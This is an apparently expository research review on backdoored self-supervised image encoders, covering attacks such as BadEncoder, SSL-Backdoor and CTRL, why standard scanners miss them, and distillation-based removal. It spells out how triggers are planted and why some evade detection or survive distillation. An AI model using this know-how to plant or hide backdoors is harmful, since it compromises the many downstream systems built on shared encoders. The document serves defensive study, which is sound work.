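# Removing and detecting backdoors in self-supervised encoders by distillation and trigger inversion

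## What is a backdoored encoder, and why do ordinary defences fail on it?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, usually an image, into a list of numbers called an embedding, which other models use in place of the input. Training a good encoder takes a lot of data and computing power, so a few companies and research groups train and publish encoders, and many people build on the same one. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoor in an encoder can affect the classifiers that other people build on it, because they all use its embeddings. Those people often know little about where the encoder came from. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, note that such encoders are also part of large vision-language models, so the risk extends well beyond image classifiers.

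### How an encoder learns without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself. For images, the most common form in this field is contrastive learning. For example, the training procedure might crop a photograph of a truck at random in two different ways and blur one of the crops. It then trains the network to produce similar embeddings for the two crops and dissimilar embeddings for different photographs. Pictures of trucks tend to end up with similar embeddings, even though none of them are labelled as trucks.

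SimCLR, a widely used contrastive algorithm, takes a batch of $N$ images and alters each one twice, which gives $2N$ pictures. The encoder embeds every picture, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps each embedding to a second vector $z$. For two pictures $i$ and $j$ that come from the same photograph, the loss, in a slightly shorter notation than that of Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, is

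$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(z_i,\,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,s(z_i,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the vectors of the two matching pictures, and $z_k$ is the vector of any picture in the batch. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The sum runs over all $2N$ pictures except $i$, so no picture is compared with itself. When $z_i$ is much more similar to $z_j$ than to any other vector in the batch, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. Training adjusts the encoder and the projection head to lower the total loss over all matching pairs.

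CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, applies the same idea to images and text, with a separate encoder for each. A batch of $N$ pairs gives $N$ true matches and $N(N-1)$ false ones, and training raises the cosine similarity of the true matches and lowers that of the false ones.

To use an encoder for a particular task, a developer usually freezes its weights and trains a small network, called the downstream classifier, on its embeddings of a modest number of labelled images. Jia and colleagues used a classifier with two hidden layers, but a single linear layer is often enough. CLIP also allows zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled images. The developer writes a sentence such as "A photo of a truck" for each class, embeds the sentences with the text encoder, and assigns each image to the class whose sentence embedding is nearest to the image's embedding.

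### Two routes for the attacker

The defence paper *DEFUSE* (2026) separates attackers who control the whole training process from attackers who can only add material to the training data. Both want the result described in *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), in which the encoder embeds a clean image almost exactly as an encoder without a backdoor would, but places any image with the trigger in the cluster of a class the attacker chose.

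BadEncoder takes the first route, model tampering. The attacker starts with a clean encoder $f$ and trains a modified copy $f'$. This takes a collection of unlabelled images, a trigger $e$ (by default a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in the corner of a 32 by 32 image) and a reference image $r$ of the attack target, for instance a truck photograph from the internet. Writing $x \oplus e$ for image $x$ with the trigger on it, and $s$ for cosine similarity, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

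$$L_0 = -\,\mathrm{avg}_x\, s(f'(x \oplus e), f'(r)), \quad L_1 = -\,s(f'(r), f(r)), \quad L_2 = -\,\mathrm{avg}_x\, s(f'(x), f(x))$$

The first term makes triggered images embed like the truck. The second keeps the truck's embedding where the clean encoder put it, so that a downstream classifier will still recognise it as a truck. The third does the same for every clean image, which hides the tampering. Jia and colleagues tested this on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then built a downstream classifier for STL-10, another ten-class photograph set. The classifier assigned 99.73% of triggered images to "truck". Its accuracy on clean images was 76.18%, against 76.14% with the untampered encoder. All three terms mattered. The attack's success rate fell to 59.15% without the second term and to 9.09% without the third, and removing the third also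 made accuracy on clean images fall sharply.

The second route, data poisoning, requires much less of the attacker. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, considered an attacker who puts marked images on the web and waits for a data-collection script to pick them up. This attacker has no control over training and does not need to know the network's design. Their main experiment used ImageNet-100, a hundred-class collection of photographs. They chose one class at random and pasted a small coloured patch at random positions on half of its images, about 650 pictures or 0.5% of the data. Code and later papers call this attack SSL-Backdoor, though some papers call it BASSL.

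Saha and colleagues suggest that a patch can become tied to a class without carrying a label because it helps the network match two altered versions of an image. The patch looks nearly the same in both versions, so detecting it is an easy way to match them. Since the patch appears only alongside the target class, the network comes to treat it as part of that class. Their controls fit this explanation. The attack mostly stopped working when the patch appeared in only one of the two versions. It also hardly affected two older self-supervised methods, which solve jigsaw puzzles or predict rotations and never train the network to match two versions of an image.

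CTRL is also a poisoning attack, but its trigger is a faint change spread over the whole image. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, raise the strength of selected frequencies in an image's colour channels, which the eye barely notices and which random cropping cannot cut away. Their reasoning puts the earlier explanation into algebra. Suppose the embedding of a poisoned image is a mixture, $(1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$, where $x$ is now the target-class image, $r$ the trigger and $\alpha$ the trigger's weight between 0 and 1. Pulling two versions of that image together means raising the product of two such mixtures. Multiplying out gives one term that aligns the image with itself, one that aligns the trigger with itself, and a cross term

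$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(f(x)^{\top} f(r^{+}) + f(r)^{\top} f(x^{+})\right)$$

in which the plus sign marks the second version. The cross term aligns the trigger with the target class, so ordinary contrastive training does the attacker's work. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and SimCLR as the training method, CTRL reached a success rate of 85.3%, against 33.2% for SSL-Backdoor.

### Reading an attack success rate

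Nearly every experiment uses two metrics. Clean accuracy is a downstream classifier's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class. A good attack keeps clean accuracy close to that of an encoder without a backdoor and raises the attack success rate towards 100%. A good defence should lower the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy.

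Even without a backdoor, the attack success rate is usually above zero, because most papers compute it over the whole test set, including images that really do belong to the attacker's class. On a balanced ten-class task, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would score 10%, and so would one that guessed at random. Jia and colleagues measured this baseline by showing triggered images to classifiers built on clean encoders. The rate was 10.38% on STL-10 and 2.79% on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. It was 37.53% on SVHN, a set of house-number digits, because the attacker's class, "one", is the most common digit there. A weak classifier can raise the baseline further. Without a backdoor, CLIP's zero-shot classifier got only 11.73% of clean SVHN images right and put 53.55% of triggered ones in the attacker's class.

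Failed attacks still have a success rate of about 10% on ten-class datasets and about 1% on hundred-class ones. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) adapted two whole-image triggers from supervised learning to encoders and got rates of 10.23% and 10.02% on STL-10, which they interpreted as failure. When Li and colleagues fixed the SSL-Backdoor patch in a corner, where cropping often removes it, the rate fell to between 10.5% and 11.2% on CIFAR-10 and to about 1.2% on CIFAR-100. This supports Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), who report in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* that a rate of 10% to 20% remains after repair in some settings, but note that an untainted classifier gives a comparable rate on the same images.

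When a dataset has many classes, even a low attack success rate can indicate a backdoor. Saha and colleagues reported false positives, meaning images wrongly assigned to the target class, instead of a success rate. With MoCo v2, a contrastive method, the patch produced 461 false positives on average, against 23 for a clean encoder. The validation set has 50 images in each of 100 classes, so 461 is about 9% of the images from other classes. That rate would not suggest a backdoor on CIFAR-10, which has only 10 classes, but here it is about twenty times the clean encoder's rate. BYOL, another self-supervised method, averaged 1,442 false positives under the same attack.

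*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure that removes most of the ambiguity. It counts an image from outside the attacker's class only if the classifier puts it in that class with the trigger but not without it, then divides the count by the total number of images from outside that class. On a medical task with two classes, tumour or no tumour, one older attack scored 57% by the usual measure and 1.9% by this one. Nearly all of its apparent success came from images that the classifier would have put in the attacker's class without the trigger.

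Even a very low attack success rate can be misleading. When Jia and colleagues repeated their attack with a different truck photograph as the reference image, the success rate was 0.23%, far below chance. The downstream classifier had not recognised that photograph as a truck. Presumably the triggered images still clustered around it in the embedding space and received the same wrong label. The backdoor in the encoder may have been just as strong, and the attack might have succeeded against a classifier with different classes.

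### What the defender knows

A defender who downloads an encoder has the network itself and can usually collect some images, but may have no labels for them. A small set of trusted images is called the clean set. The defender does not know whether the encoder has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like, which image or class the attack targets, or what tasks other people will use the encoder for.

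Papers differ in how much data the defender has. Han and colleagues give the defender 2,000 images, 4% of the size of the original training set. Feng and colleagues allow less than a tenth of the training data, and also test the case where the defender has none of it and must use a different dataset. They point out that a defender with the full set could train a clean encoder and would not need to examine a suspect one. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, assume a small unlabelled sample that may come from another source. These requirements are small compared with those of training an encoder, but the data must also be trusted, since a set scraped from the same web pages as the poisoned data might contain the trigger too.

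### Why scanning the classifiers is not enough

One way to check a suspect encoder is to build a downstream classifier on it and run existing backdoor detectors on that classifier. Neural Cleanse, the best known, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign images of other classes to a given class. In a backdoored classifier, one class should need an unusually small pattern, and an anomaly index above 2 counts as a detection. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find any that push the output towards one class whatever the input. It then reconstructs a trigger from those neurons and scores how often the trigger works, with a score above 0.88 counting as a detection.

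Feng and colleagues tested both tools on an encoder they had trained on CIFAR-10 and backdoored with an SVHN image of the digit one as the attack target. They built three downstream classifiers on this encoder. Both tools flagged the SVHN classifier, where the attack worked on every triggered image, but did not flag the STL-10 and GTSRB classifiers. Zheng and colleagues later repeated the test with poisoned encoders whose target class was "airplane".

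| Backdoor | Downstream task | Does the task include the target class? | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | ABS (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target image of a "one" (Feng and colleagues) | SVHN | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| | STL-10 | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| SSL-Backdoor (Zheng and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| | STL-10 | Yes | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| | GTSRB | No | 1.68 | 0.29 |
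| CTRL (Zheng and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| | STL-10 | Yes | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | No | 1.16 | 0.37 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that to use a scanner, a defender must know the attack target and the matching task, which the defender has no good way of finding out. There are many possible tasks, and the labelled data for the right one may be private. The scanners' failure to detect anything in the other classifiers is a little surprising, since those classifiers must still assign triggered images to some class. One possible reason is that an STL-10 classifier has been trained on no images with embeddings near that of a house number, so it doesn't firmly assign that region to any class.

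Testing on the right task does not guarantee detection either. SSL-Backdoor only just crossed both thresholds on CIFAR-10, and both tools missed it on STL-10, even though STL-10 also has an airplane class. Both tools missed CTRL in every test. Li and colleagues had already found that Neural Cleanse failed on CTRL in every trial, with an average index of 0.72. Jia and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers for exactly the tasks that BadEncoder had targeted and got indices of 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25, all below the threshold. The 1.34 was for SVHN with "one" as the target, almost the same set-up in which Feng and colleagues got 2.18. Because results can vary this much between similar encoders, passing the test is weak evidence of safety, even when the defender guesses the task correctly.

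Scanning a downstream classifier isn't possible in zero-shot use, because there is no trained classifier to scan. It is also slow when many tasks must be covered, since each needs its own classifier and scan. In a timing comparison by Feng and colleagues, training a single downstream classifier took about an hour, and the scan then took several minutes.

Other ordinary defences did no better. MNTD trains a detector on examples of clean and backdoored models. When Jia and colleagues gave it 200 of each, it was right half the time on downstream classifiers, no better than guessing, and 52% of the time when applied directly to encoders. More examples might help, but Feng and colleagues say the full method needs 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored encoders, and that a single backdoored one takes 48 hours to make. PatchGuard is meant to prove that no small patch can change a classifier's prediction,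 but it gave no guarantees against BadEncoder, with a certified accuracy of 0% on all three tasks.

Defences that look for unusual inputs have a different problem. One of them, SCAn, searches for triggered images whose embeddings stand apart from the rest of their class. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it caught 97% of triggered images in a supervised backdoor with a patch trigger, but only 28% in CTRL. CTRL works by mixing triggered images with the target class in the embedding space. Li and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to this mixing, which would leave few outliers to find. The type of trigger also explains part of the gap, since SCAn caught only 63% when they used CTRL's whole-image trigger in a supervised backdoor.

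### Working on the encoder itself

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or inner activity of another, the teacher. A defender can take the suspect encoder as the teacher and show both networks only the clean set. Saha and colleagues, who first tried this against their own attack, expected that the student would not learn to link the trigger with the target class, because it would never see the trigger. The defender needs no labels and does not have to guess the trigger or first decide whether the encoder is backdoored. However, the method does not carry over unchanged from classifiers. An earlier technique, NAD, makes its teacher by training the suspect model a little further on clean data. When Han and colleagues did this with encoders, the teacher overfitted the small clean set, lost some of its general ability, and kept the backdoor.

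Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for a pattern that acts on a model as a trigger would. Neural Cleanse runs this search for each class, but an encoder has no classes, so the search has to use its embeddings instead. DECREE, Feng and colleagues' method, looks for a small pattern that gives unrelated images similar embeddings. Zheng and colleagues first sort the embeddings into clusters and treat each cluster as a possible target. An unusually small or faint pattern is evidence of a backdoor. The defender can also use the pattern for unlearning, which trains the encoder further so that it ignores the recovered trigger. How well this works depends on how closely the pattern matches the real trigger.

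## How does distillation on clean images remove a backdoor?

Saha and colleagues expected distillation to work because the student never sees the trigger. Writing the argument out shows what it depends on.

### Why a backdoor tends to stay behind

Call the suspect encoder $f'$ and split its output into two parts:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + g(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding that an encoder without the backdoor would give, and $g(x)$ is what the backdoor adds. On a triggered image, $g(x)$ is large and moves the embedding towards the attack target. On a clean image it is close to zero, because the attacker wants the encoder to look normal, and the third term of BadEncoder's loss is meant to keep it small. A student trained on clean images therefore learns to approximate $f$ and gets very little information about $g$. Its response to a triggered image depends on how it happens to generalise from ordinary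 photographs to an odd coloured patch, so there is no particular reason for the embedding to land in the cluster the attacker chose.

This argument applies when the student starts without the backdoor. Some methods start from a copy of the suspect encoder, so the student already has the neurons that produce $g$. Clean images barely activate those neurons, so training on clean images does little to change them, and the backdoor can survive.

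The best direct evidence for dormancy comes from image classifiers trained with labels. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ImageNet classifiers backdoors with four well-known kinds of trigger, ranging from a small patch to a slight warping of the whole image. The attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of triggered images in these classifiers, but on less than 1% in every student distilled from them on clean images. Lee and colleagues also identified the internal channels that contributed most to the attacker's class on triggered images. On 20,000 clean images, these channels ranked in roughly the bottom fifth by contribution for all four triggers.

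A channel in the bottom fifth may still be slightly active, which weakens the argument. The student will copy whatever $g$ adds to the teacher's output on clean images. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee and colleagues built an attack that exploits this. The attacker finds a pattern that many clean images share, such as a similar corner or similar coarse brightness, and relabels those images as the attacker's class. Imposing the same pattern on a new image then triggers the backdoor. Because ordinary images activate this backdoor throughout distillation, it still succeeded 95% to 99% of the time in the students. *BackWeak* (2025) also describes a way to plant backdoors through distillation, using weak triggers.

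Self-supervised training has no labels to change, so the relabelling attack does not carry over directly. But an encoder may still pass on traces of the backdoor through its embeddings, since each has hundreds of numbers and the student copies all of them, or the similarities computed from them. In a poisoning attack, the encoder learns the trigger and the target class together, so the embeddings of clean target-class images may have shifted slightly towards the trigger's embedding. A student would copy this shift, but to inherit a working backdoor it would also have to connect the trigger pattern with that region of the embedding space. For that, the clean images would need to contain something that resembles the trigger. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain anything like a bright artificial patch, but they might contain something like a faint change in an image's frequencies.

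### Copying similarities with CompRess

Distillation was first developed for classifiers, where the student learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities. An encoder has no classes, so the student has to match something else, most simply the embeddings themselves. Saha and colleagues instead used a method from *CompRess* (Abbasi Koohpayegani, Tejankar and Pirsiavash, 2020), designed to compress large self-supervised encoders into small ones, in which the student matches the teacher's similarities between images. This preserves more of the teacher's ability. When a 50-layer encoder was compressed into an 18-layer one, a linear classifier on the student reached 62.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 52.2% for a student that matched embeddings directly.

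CompRess takes an image, called the query, and a large random collection of other images, called anchors. The teacher embeds them all, and the method scales every embedding to length 1. It then computes the cosine similarity between the query and each anchor and turns the similarities into probabilities. For query $i$ and anchor $j$, the teacher's probability is

$$p^i_j(t) = \frac{e^{\,t_i^{\top} t_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\,t_i^{\top} t_k/\tau}}$$

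where $t_i$ is the teacher's embedding of the query, $t_j$ and $t_k$ are its embeddings of anchors, $n$ is the number of anchors and $\tau$ is a temperature. The student produces a distribution $p^i(s)$ over the same anchors. Training adjusts the student to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, summed over all queries:

$$L = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left(p^i(t)\,\|\,p^i(s)\right)$$

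The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the distribution favours the anchors most similar to the query. Suppose a query has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to three anchors. With $\tau = 1$, the three probabilities are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, so the distribution barely distinguishes a close neighbour from a distant one. With $\tau = 0.04$, the value Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues used for most of their teachers, they are about 0.92, 0.08 and 0.00004. Training at this temperature mainly pushes the student to give each image the same nearest neighbours that it has in the teacher's embedding space. This requires a varied set of anchors, since an image may have no close neighbour in a small batch. CompRess therefore stores the embeddings of up to 128,000 images from recent batches.

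Saha and colleagues chose the variant that compares the student's embedding of the query with the teacher's embeddings of the anchors, so the student has to place its embeddings in the same space as the teacher's. The backdoor makes target-class images the nearest neighbours of any image with the trigger. No clean query has the trigger, so this effect never appears in the distributions that the student learns to match.

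For the test, they used a stronger attack than in their main experiment, putting the patch on every image of the target class, which makes up 1% of the ImageNet-100 training data. They trained encoders on this data with MoCo v2 and distilled them on clean subsets of three sizes. The results below are averages over ten pairs of target class and trigger.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | False positives on clean images | False positives on triggered images |
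|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without poison | 49.9% | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| Poisoned | 50.1% | 26.2 | 1,683.2 |
| Distilled on 25% of the data | 44.6% | 34.5 | 37.9 |
| Distilled on 10% | 38.3% | 40.5 | 44.8 |
| Distilled on 5% | 32.1% | 41.0 | 53.7 |

Of the 4,950 validation images from other classes, the poisoned encoder sent 34% to the target class and the distilled encoders sent about 1%, the same rate as random guessing. As the clean set shrinks, false positives on triggered images rise from 38 to 54, but those on clean images also rise, from 34.5 to 41.0. Most of the increase probably comes from a weaker classifier making more mistakes of every kind, rather than from the backdoor returning. Even with the 5% clean set, the trigger adds only about 13 false positives.

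Accuracy depends much more on the amount of clean data. With a quarter of the dataset (roughly 32,000 images), accuracy falls by 5.5 percentage points. With 5% (roughly 6,300 images), it falls by 18 points, more than a third of the encoder's accuracy. Few defenders will have trusted copies of a quarter of the original training data.

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, object that trusted data may be hard to get and may have biases. Their alternative, PatchSearch, cleans the training data instead of the encoder. It looks for small patches that, when pasted onto other images, move those images into the same cluster. It then removes the images that seem to contain such patches and trains a new encoder on the rest. Against the same attack, the new encoder had 49.4% clean accuracy and 50.3 false positives on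 triggered images, without using any trusted data. On these figures, PatchSearch is the better defence for whoever trained the encoder. Someone who has only downloaded the encoder usually lacks the training data and so cannot use PatchSearch.

### Matching attention maps

Distilling into a new student discards the suspect encoder's weights and, when the clean set is small, much of its ability. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) tries to keep both by repairing the suspect network in place. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind CTRL, developed it for classifiers. The teacher is a copy of the backdoored classifier that the defender has fine-tuned, or trained a little further, on clean labelled images. The student is the original backdoored classifier, which learns to match the teacher's inner activity on the same images.

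The two networks are compared through attention maps, which have nothing to do with the attention mechanism in language models. A convolutional layer $l$ produces a stack of $C$ grids of numbers, one grid per channel, in which each position corresponds to a part of the image. Write $F^l_i$ for the grid of channel $i$. The attention map squares every number and adds up the channels:

$$A(F^l) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \left|F^l_i\right|^2$$

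The result is a single grid that is brightest where the layer responds most strongly. When Li and colleagues gave a backdoored classifier an image with a patch in the corner, its maps were brightest at the patch. NAD computes a map after each group of layers in the teacher $T$ and the student $S$, scales each map to length 1, and measures the distance between them:

$$L_{\mathrm{NAD}} = \left\| \frac{A(F^l_T)}{\|A(F^l_T)\|_2} - \frac{A(F^l_S)}{\|A(F^l_S)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

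The full loss adds these distances, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, to the classification error on the labelled clean images. A larger $\beta$ removes more of the backdoor but eventually lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues used a different $\beta$ for each attack, but a defender who does not know the attack could not do this. They suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

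With 5% of the clean training data, NAD lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone lowered the success rate only to 37.4%, with almost the same accuracy. So matching the attention maps clearly helped remove the backdoor in classifiers, even though both networks had started with it.

It is less clear why this works, because dormancy should protect the backdoor here. Li and colleagues argue that an attention map adds up all the channels, so the neurons behind the backdoor receive a training signal even when clean images do not activate them. The formula only partly supports this. The derivative of $|F^l_i|^2$ with respect to $F^l_i$ is $2F^l_i$, so a slightly active channel receives a small signal and a completely inactive one receives none. The explanation could therefore only apply to channels that clean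 images activate weakly, and measurements by Lee and colleagues suggest that many backdoor channels are like this.

### Which parts of the method matter

Without labels, a defender who applies NAD to an encoder instead of a classifier must drop the classification error and fine-tune the teacher with a self-supervised loss. Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Distillation in Mitigating Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoder*, adapted NAD in this way and then varied its parts. They trained 18-layer ResNet encoders on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and attacked them with BadEncoder and SSL-Backdoor, strengthening the second attack by poisoning more of the target class than usual. The defender had 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images. They measured the results with downstream classifiers for GTSRB, SVHN and STL-10.

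They compared four teachers, each a repaired version of the suspect encoder:

- Fine-tuning trains the encoder further on the clean set.
- Fine-pruning first removes neurons that seem to contribute little, then fine-tunes the rest.
- ANP disturbs the neurons adversarially and removes those that react most, on the theory that backdoor neurons are more fragile.
- MOTH reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the encoder to ignore it.

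Each teacher was paired with three students. The first was the suspect encoder itself, as in NAD. The second had the same architecture but started from random weights. The third, the warm-up student, also started from random weights but had some contrastive training on the clean set before distillation. All three learned by matching the teacher's attention maps. The table gives attack success rate, then clean accuracy, averaged over both attacks and all three downstream tasks. Before any defence, attack success averaged 80.6% and clean accuracy averaged 74.4%.

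| Teacher | Teacher alone | Suspect encoder as student | Random student | Warm-up student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 / 68.9 | 18.4 / 70.1 | 11.7 / 69.9 | 12.1 / 69.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 21.0 / 66.5 | 15.8 / 69.5 | 11.5 / 63.7 | 10.5 / 69.8 |
| ANP | 20.1 / 61.5 | 20.4 / 68.9 | 12.8 / 65.1 | 16.9 / 69.5 |
| MOTH | 33.5 / 60.3 | 23.3 / 64.0 | 15.1 / 54.7 | 13.2 / 65.4 |

Han and colleagues recommend the fine-tuned teacher with the warm-up student. This pair lowered the attack success rate from 80.59% to 12.07% and reduced accuracy by 4.88 points. The abstract of their paper reports a smaller fall, from 80.87% to 27.51%, but those two numbers are not comparable. The 80.87% is close to the average over both attacks, while the 27.51% is the result for BadEncoder alone with the suspect encoder as the student.

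They favor the fine-tuned teacher because, they argue, the other three methods came from supervised learning and fit encoders poorly. The teachers' scores support this. On GTSRB with BadEncoder, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.3% for the fine-tuned teacher, but to 55.4% and 53.0% for the ANP and MOTH teachers. They favor the warm-up student because it starts without a backdoor, unlike the suspect encoder, and with some useful features, unlike a random network. Averaged over the four teachers, the attack success rate was 13.2% for the warm-up student, 19.5% for the suspect encoder and 12.8% for the random student, but the random student's accuracy was about five points lower than the warm-up student's.

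That loss of accuracy comes almost entirely from the weaker teachers. Three combinations tie on the score Han and colleagues use for ranking, which averages clean accuracy with a measure of resistance to the attack. They are the fine-tuned teacher with a random student, the same teacher with a warm-up student, and the fine-pruned teacher with a warm-up student. The small differences between them are probably noise. When the researchers varied the length of training from 100 to 1,000 epochs, the attack success rate on SVHN moved between 22.9% and 41.0%, which alone would shift an average over six results by three points. The tables may also contain copying errors, because three pairs of results from different set-ups, including one pair that involves the recommended combination, are identical to the second decimal in both accuracy and attack success rate.

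The study gives firmer support for starting from a new network. With all four teachers, including fine-pruning, the student that began as the suspect encoder kept a higher attack success rate than the other two students. The dormancy explanation predicts this result, and Han and colleagues suggest that the backdoor stays inactive in such a student during training and so escapes correction.

Much of the repair happened before distillation, when fine-tuning alone lowered the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 17.8%. Standard NAD, which uses the suspect encoder as the student, then made no improvement on average, and against BadEncoder the student's rate was higher than the teacher's (27.5% versus 21.6%). Distilling to a new network lowered the average by about six more points and raised accuracy slightly.

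Fine-tuning does not always do this well. In tests of MIMIC, another distillation method, a fine-tuned encoder kept its backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned a whole backdoored encoder on labelled data for the downstream task, which reduced false positives on triggered images from 1,709 to 686, but a clean encoder would have had about 20. Their encoder was a vision transformer, a larger network of a different type, and they used a different fine-tuning procedure, so the results do not conflict directly. Still, a defender shouldn't count on fine-tuning to produce a clean teacher.

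Against BadEncoder, the best student had attack success rates of 12.2% on STL-10, 5.1% on GTSRB and 28.5% on SVHN. Jia and colleagues had found rates of 10.4%, 2.8% and 37.5% on these tasks with no backdoor at all. Their figures can serve as a baseline because Han and colleagues' undefended STL-10 results match theirs to the second decimal, so the encoder and attack targets were probably the same. The student's SVHN rate is below the baseline and the other two are only about two points above it. By this comparison, very little of the backdoor remained. Han and colleagues attribute the high SVHN rate to noisy images, in which neighbouring digits crowd the one to be read, but a simpler explanation is that the rate is high on SVHN even without a backdoor. Standard NAD left a rate of 51.7% on SVHN, well above the baseline.

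The choice of loss mattered mainly for accuracy. Han and colleagues compared six, all with the fine-tuned teacher and the warm-up student:

| What the loss matches | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps, as in NAD (ATD) | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| Embeddings (FitNets) | 13.9% | 69.5% |
| Correlations between embeddings (CC) | 15.8% | 64.8% |
| Attention restricted to the most important features (AFD) | 11.2% | 49.2% |
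| Similarities between images, layer by layer (SP) | 14.3% | 62.8% |
| Outputs of several layers (KD) | 17.3% | 64.4% |

AFD had the lowest attack success rate but lost about 25 points of accuracy, which makes the encoder nearly useless. Among the other methods, matching attention maps gave the lowest attack success rate. But that rate was less than two points below the one from plain matching of embeddings, and accuracy was the same, so attention maps may add little once the student starts from a new network.

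Repeating the procedure, with each student supplying the next teacher, did not help. On GTSRB the attack success rate stayed near 5% while accuracy fell, probably because each round overfitted the same small clean set. More clean data raised accuracy, as it had for CompRess, from 66.2% with 1% of the GTSRB training data to 74.3% with 6%. The attack success rate showed no such trend, and on STL-10 it was lowest with the smallest clean set. This fits the dormancy argument that the backdoor fails to transfer because the clean images lack the trigger, however many the defender has.

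### Larger triggers and deeper networks

Besides BadEncoder's default 10-pixel square, Han and colleagues tried squares of 3, 5 and 15 pixels on the same small images. Distillation removed the backdoor at every size up to 10 pixels. At 15 pixels, the attack still worked on 36.3% of STL-10 images after distillation, but on only 1.4% of GTSRB images. They attribute the STL-10 result to the strength of such a large trigger, and the GTSRB result to the simplicity of traffic signs. The 15-pixel square covers more than a fifth of the image, so some of the remaining errors on STL-10 may occur because it hides the object. Testing a clean encoder with the same square would show how many. An attacker would have trouble hiding a trigger this large anyway.

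They also tested deeper networks, using STL-10 and, to judge by the figures, the suspect encoder as the student:

| Encoder | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% → 24.4% | 77.8% → 71.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.9% → 10.1% | 77.4% → 70.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% → 12.3% | 77.7% → 72.4% |

The two deeper encoders ended at about 10%, the rate expected on a ten-class task without a backdoor. Han and colleagues reason that more layers add more terms to the loss and so make distillation stronger. But the original version of NAD has one term for each group of layers, and all three networks have four groups. If the adapted version works the same way, the number of terms can't explain the difference. The difference could also be chance, since there is only one result per network.

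Saha and colleagues trained with MoCo v2 and Han and colleagues with SimCLR, both contrastive algorithms. Every encoder was a ResNet. An attempt to extend Han and colleagues' study to vision transformers failed because BadEncoder reduced their accuracy to less than 30%, leaving no useful encoder to defend. All the triggers were visible patches, so these results provide little evidence about CTRL or the later attacks BLTO and DRUPE.

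### Would the clean images be enough on their own?

A defender with a clean set could also discard the suspect encoder and train a new one on those images. The new encoder could not contain the attacker's backdoor, whether or not the backdoor stays dormant on clean images. Distillation is worth doing only if it produces a more accurate encoder than this, so the obvious control is a student trained on the clean set with no teacher.

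None of these studies reports results for the control, an encoder trained from scratch on the same images used for distillation. Saha and colleagues report 32.1% accuracy for a student distilled on 5% of ImageNet-100, but give no control figure. Tejankar and colleagues reprint the results without adding one. Han and colleagues trained such an encoder as their warm-up student before distillation, but did not report its score.

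The closest evidence comes from classifiers. Li and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10, with labels, and got accuracies of 61% to 65%. The backdoored classifier repaired by NAD with the same amount of data reached 81%, so reusing the suspect network added at least 16 points. But NAD starts from the suspect network's weights, which already hold most of what that network learned from the full dataset. A new student learns only from the teacher's responses to the clean images, so its advantage over training without a teacher could be much smaller.

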